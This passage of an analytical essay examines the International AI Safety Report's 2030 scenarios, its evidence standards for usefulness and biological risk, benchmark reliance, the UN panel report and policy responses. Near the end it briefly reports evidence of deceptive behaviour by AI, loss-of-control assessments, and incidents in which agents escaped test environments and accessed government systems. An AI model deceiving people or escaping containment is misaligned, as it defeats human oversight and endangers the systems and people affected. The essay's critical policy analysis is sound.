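The Report also notes that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though the model had improved about as much as expected from the additional computing power used to train it. Neither delay nor a misleading test is the obvious problem here, since a better model can still not be worth what it costs to run. The Report takes the withdrawal as a sign that technical gains may not bring proportionate economic gains.

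### Four scenarios for 2030

For the future, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the OECD.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but with detailed prompting and review | Current methods reach their limits, or investment falls sharply | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
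| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant that remembers what matters and corrects its errors, but cannot robustly learn new skills | Current methods keep improving, but returns diminish | Antibiotics, which researchers discovered more slowly after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with some learning on the job | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome current weaknesses | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
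| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, including revising its own strategy, but still with weaker physical skills | Major breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios describe conditions under which the difference between scores and usefulness would last, but they don't explain why it exists today. A reader has reason to treat today's false statements and lost progress as lasting features of AI if they expect AI development to stall, and as temporary faults if they expect it to accelerate.

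Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They give no probabilities, so almost any outcome in 2030 would be consistent with the four taken together. Individual scenarios can still be wrong, and the first, as originally stated, already is. It assumes that capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025, but AI has since become much better at freelance projects and new mathematics. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level of capability.

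In October 2025, the Report's lead writers, Bengio and colleagues, wrote that recent advances suggested capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The Report also says in its introduction that most experts expect further improvement. But readers who see only the four scenarios could easily assume they are about equally likely.

One set of probabilities in the Report is already badly out of date. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the test's research-level problems. In a separate pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The error in the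 mathematics forecast is a reason not to rely heavily on these estimates, though it does not show that they are too low.

The scenarios also have the weakness of placing AI's abilities on a single scale, from stalled to superhuman, although the Report describes those abilities as jagged. In 2026, AI's performance in mathematics resembled the acceleration scenario, while its ability to design useful research tests looked more like one of the slower scenarios. A government that plans for one scenario at a time could be wrong about much of what it regulates.

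### Different standards for usefulness and danger

Bengio and colleagues look for results from real settings to judge whether AI is useful, but when assessing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, they give weight to a test that fails to rule out that danger.

Three companies added safeguards on this basis in 2025. OpenAI activated stronger safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent as a "precautionary approach", though it acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached a dangerous level. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning in its tests.

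Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. If they were asking whether o3 would be useful in a laboratory, they would probably warn that a test score does not show practical value. They do mention the practical barriers to making a weapon, but one of the Report's headline findings is still that danger cannot be ruled out.

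The best argument for the different standards is that the possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. If *p* is the chance of the attack without the safeguard, the expected saving is 0.5 × *p* × $100 billion, so the safeguard is worth its cost if *p* is above 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Suppose also that a $1 million AI tool would be worth $2 million to a company if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The company needs at least an even chance of success to break even. Evidence that the attack and the tool's success each had a 1% chance would justify buying the safeguard but not the tool.

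Evidence from real settings is also much harder to get for weapons. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they study harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The law may also restrict what they can study or publish. Tests can understate what a model can do, so a reassuring result may be wrong.

The main argument against the lower standard is that "cannot rule out" sets no minimum probability. A developer could truthfully use the phrase for a danger with a chance of one in 100 or one in 100 million, but in the example above, a chance of one in 100 million would not justify the safeguard. And because it is hard to prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability, some developers might never be able to rule the danger out. A filter meant to stop someone from making a weapon may also block medical researchers, who use much of the same knowledge.

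If one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other, that is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger. A government could sensibly require a safeguard because of a 1% risk, but a scientific assessment should still describe the risk as 1%. The Report's section on biological risks mostly keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the case for acting on it. It describes the evidence on how much AI helps in practice as mixed and points to the difficulty of obtaining equipment and materials. The list of key developments at the front omits those qualifications, so someone who reads only the list may mistake a lack of reassurance for a finding of danger.

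The Report does not apply the lower standard to every severe risk. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that controlled tests give only limited insight into what attackers could really do. One AI system placed in the top 3% in a high-school-level hacking contest but solved no problems in a professional one. There is also evidence from real attacks, including a developer's report in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. The Report therefore seems to depend on laboratory results for biology partly because so little other evidence exists.

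The Report uses failed tests as reassurance about loss of control, meaning AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. It concludes that current systems lack the necessary abilities, partly because agents lose track of long tasks, and it cites the same three sources as in its discussion of what agents can do. Such failures make an agent both less useful and less dangerous. This reassurance weakens as agents improve, because the struggles of 2025 agents after two hours are weak evidence that a model with a time horizon of 12 hours or more is safe.

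### Does the Report rely too much on scores?

Some critics think assessments like this one give test scores too much weight. The strongest basis for this criticism is the view that AI is a "normal technology", held by Narayanan and Kapoor, who both contributed to the Report. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as fast as people and organisations could adapt.

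If they are right, a jump in mathematics scores is little help in predicting next year's economy. The Report still opens its list of key developments with the Mathematical Olympiad and the length of programming tasks AI can complete, and puts adoption third. On this view, it should lead with how organisations use AI and what results they get.

The evidence on employment supports this criticism. Two years of chatbot use in Denmark had almost no effect on average earnings or hours, even though models improved greatly over that time. But slow adoption offers less protection against misuse. A hospital has to test a new system, get approval and train its staff, while a criminal can start using it the same day. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that in cybersecurity, a lack of standard quality checks holds back defenders but not attackers, citing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay among their sources.

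Benchmark scores are also available earlier than other evidence. Payroll data can show that AI has replaced workers only after it has happened. A government that wants time to prepare has to measure what systems can do before people use them widely, even if the measure is poor. The better response to the criticism is therefore to keep the scores and state, for each risk, whether slow adoption would delay the harm.

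### Do the limitations look too permanent?

The opposite criticism is that the Report makes AI's weaknesses look more lasting than they are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". But their table of limitations lists five things AI "cannot" do, and the entries on new mathematics and multi-day projects no longer hold as general statements.

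Publication dates make this problem worse. Developers usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model, whereas an independent study of its failures can take a year or more. The Report therefore tends to compare the successes of new models with the failures of older ones. Its Olympiad result is from July 2025, but its findings on irrelevant details in mathematics problems and on everyday life in Ethiopia come from models from 2024 or earlier. Some of the apparent unevenness could be progress between generations of models.

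Researchers need successes and failures from the same system to show that capabilities are jagged. Newer results include both, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but 20.83% on the Remote Labor Index. The unevenness is therefore real, even though particular examples of it go out of date.

In their October article, Bengio and colleagues described a different danger, that people get used to rapid progress. Abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates", which made it hard to judge how fast AI was improving. Listing each limitation with the newest model tested for it would help readers see how old the evidence was.

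### The UN panel's report

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The International AI Safety Report is a little milder, describing risk management methods as "improving but insufficient".

The panel's summary compares capabilities with safeguards, while the International AI Safety Report also compares test results with usefulness. Any claim that capabilities are outpacing safeguards needs a measure of capabilities, and if that measure is benchmarks, the panel faces the same question as the Report about what high scores mean. The summary does not mention the evaluation gap, although it lists reliability, together with management and governance, as one of the panel's seven subjects.

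On severe risks, the two bodies use a similar standard of proof. In the panel's press release, which Xinhua quotes, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Few technologies could meet such a demanding standard. Bengio also referred to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. The International AI Safety Report is more careful here and warns that such behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use.

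The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Bengio chairs one of the bodies behind them and co-chairs the other. Both reports are also hard to keep up to date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish short briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports, much like the Key Updates. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

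### How policymakers have used the evaluation gap

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI website, takes the idea directly from the International AI Safety Report. The post gives its authors' views, not the OECD's official position. It recommends five steps:

- Combine common standards with tests for particular languages, cultures and uses.
- Test systems throughout their life, including after release.
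- Train qualified examiners and find clear ways to explain results to businesses and the public.
- Adapt tests to each organisation's role, since a company that builds a model and one that uses it need to know different things.
- Involve governments, industry, researchers and civil society in designing the tests, and build on existing work.

Bengio and colleagues describe the gap without recommending a policy, whereas the post claims an emerging consensus that governments and companies must close it promptly. Better tests could narrow the gap, but no test before release can catch every failure, so the recommendation to keep testing after release is probably the most important of the five.

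According to the post, better evaluation should also increase trust, adoption and returns on investment. That will be true for systems that work well, but an accurate test could show a company that the agent it planned to buy fails one time in five, and the company might then sensibly decide against it.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, deals with the same problem, though its summary doesn't use the term "evaluation gap". The summary lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and a lack of evidence that systems are safe before release.

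Requiring such evidence would put the burden of proof on developers, much as the Report's standard for biological risks does. But if pre-release tests don't reliably predict what happens afterwards, a developer could meet the requirement and still release a dangerous system. The committee's list partly allows for this by also including mandatory incident reporting and powers to restrict or halt deployment, which would let a regulator act on evidence that no test had provided.

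The International AI Safety Report looks for measured benefits but accepts more speculative evidence of danger. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does almost the opposite. Its case for AI's benefits begins with a forecast, an OECD projection that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in additional output annually. To argue that AI has damaged public trust, the committee cites recent incidents in which agents escaped from test environments and gained access to government systems.
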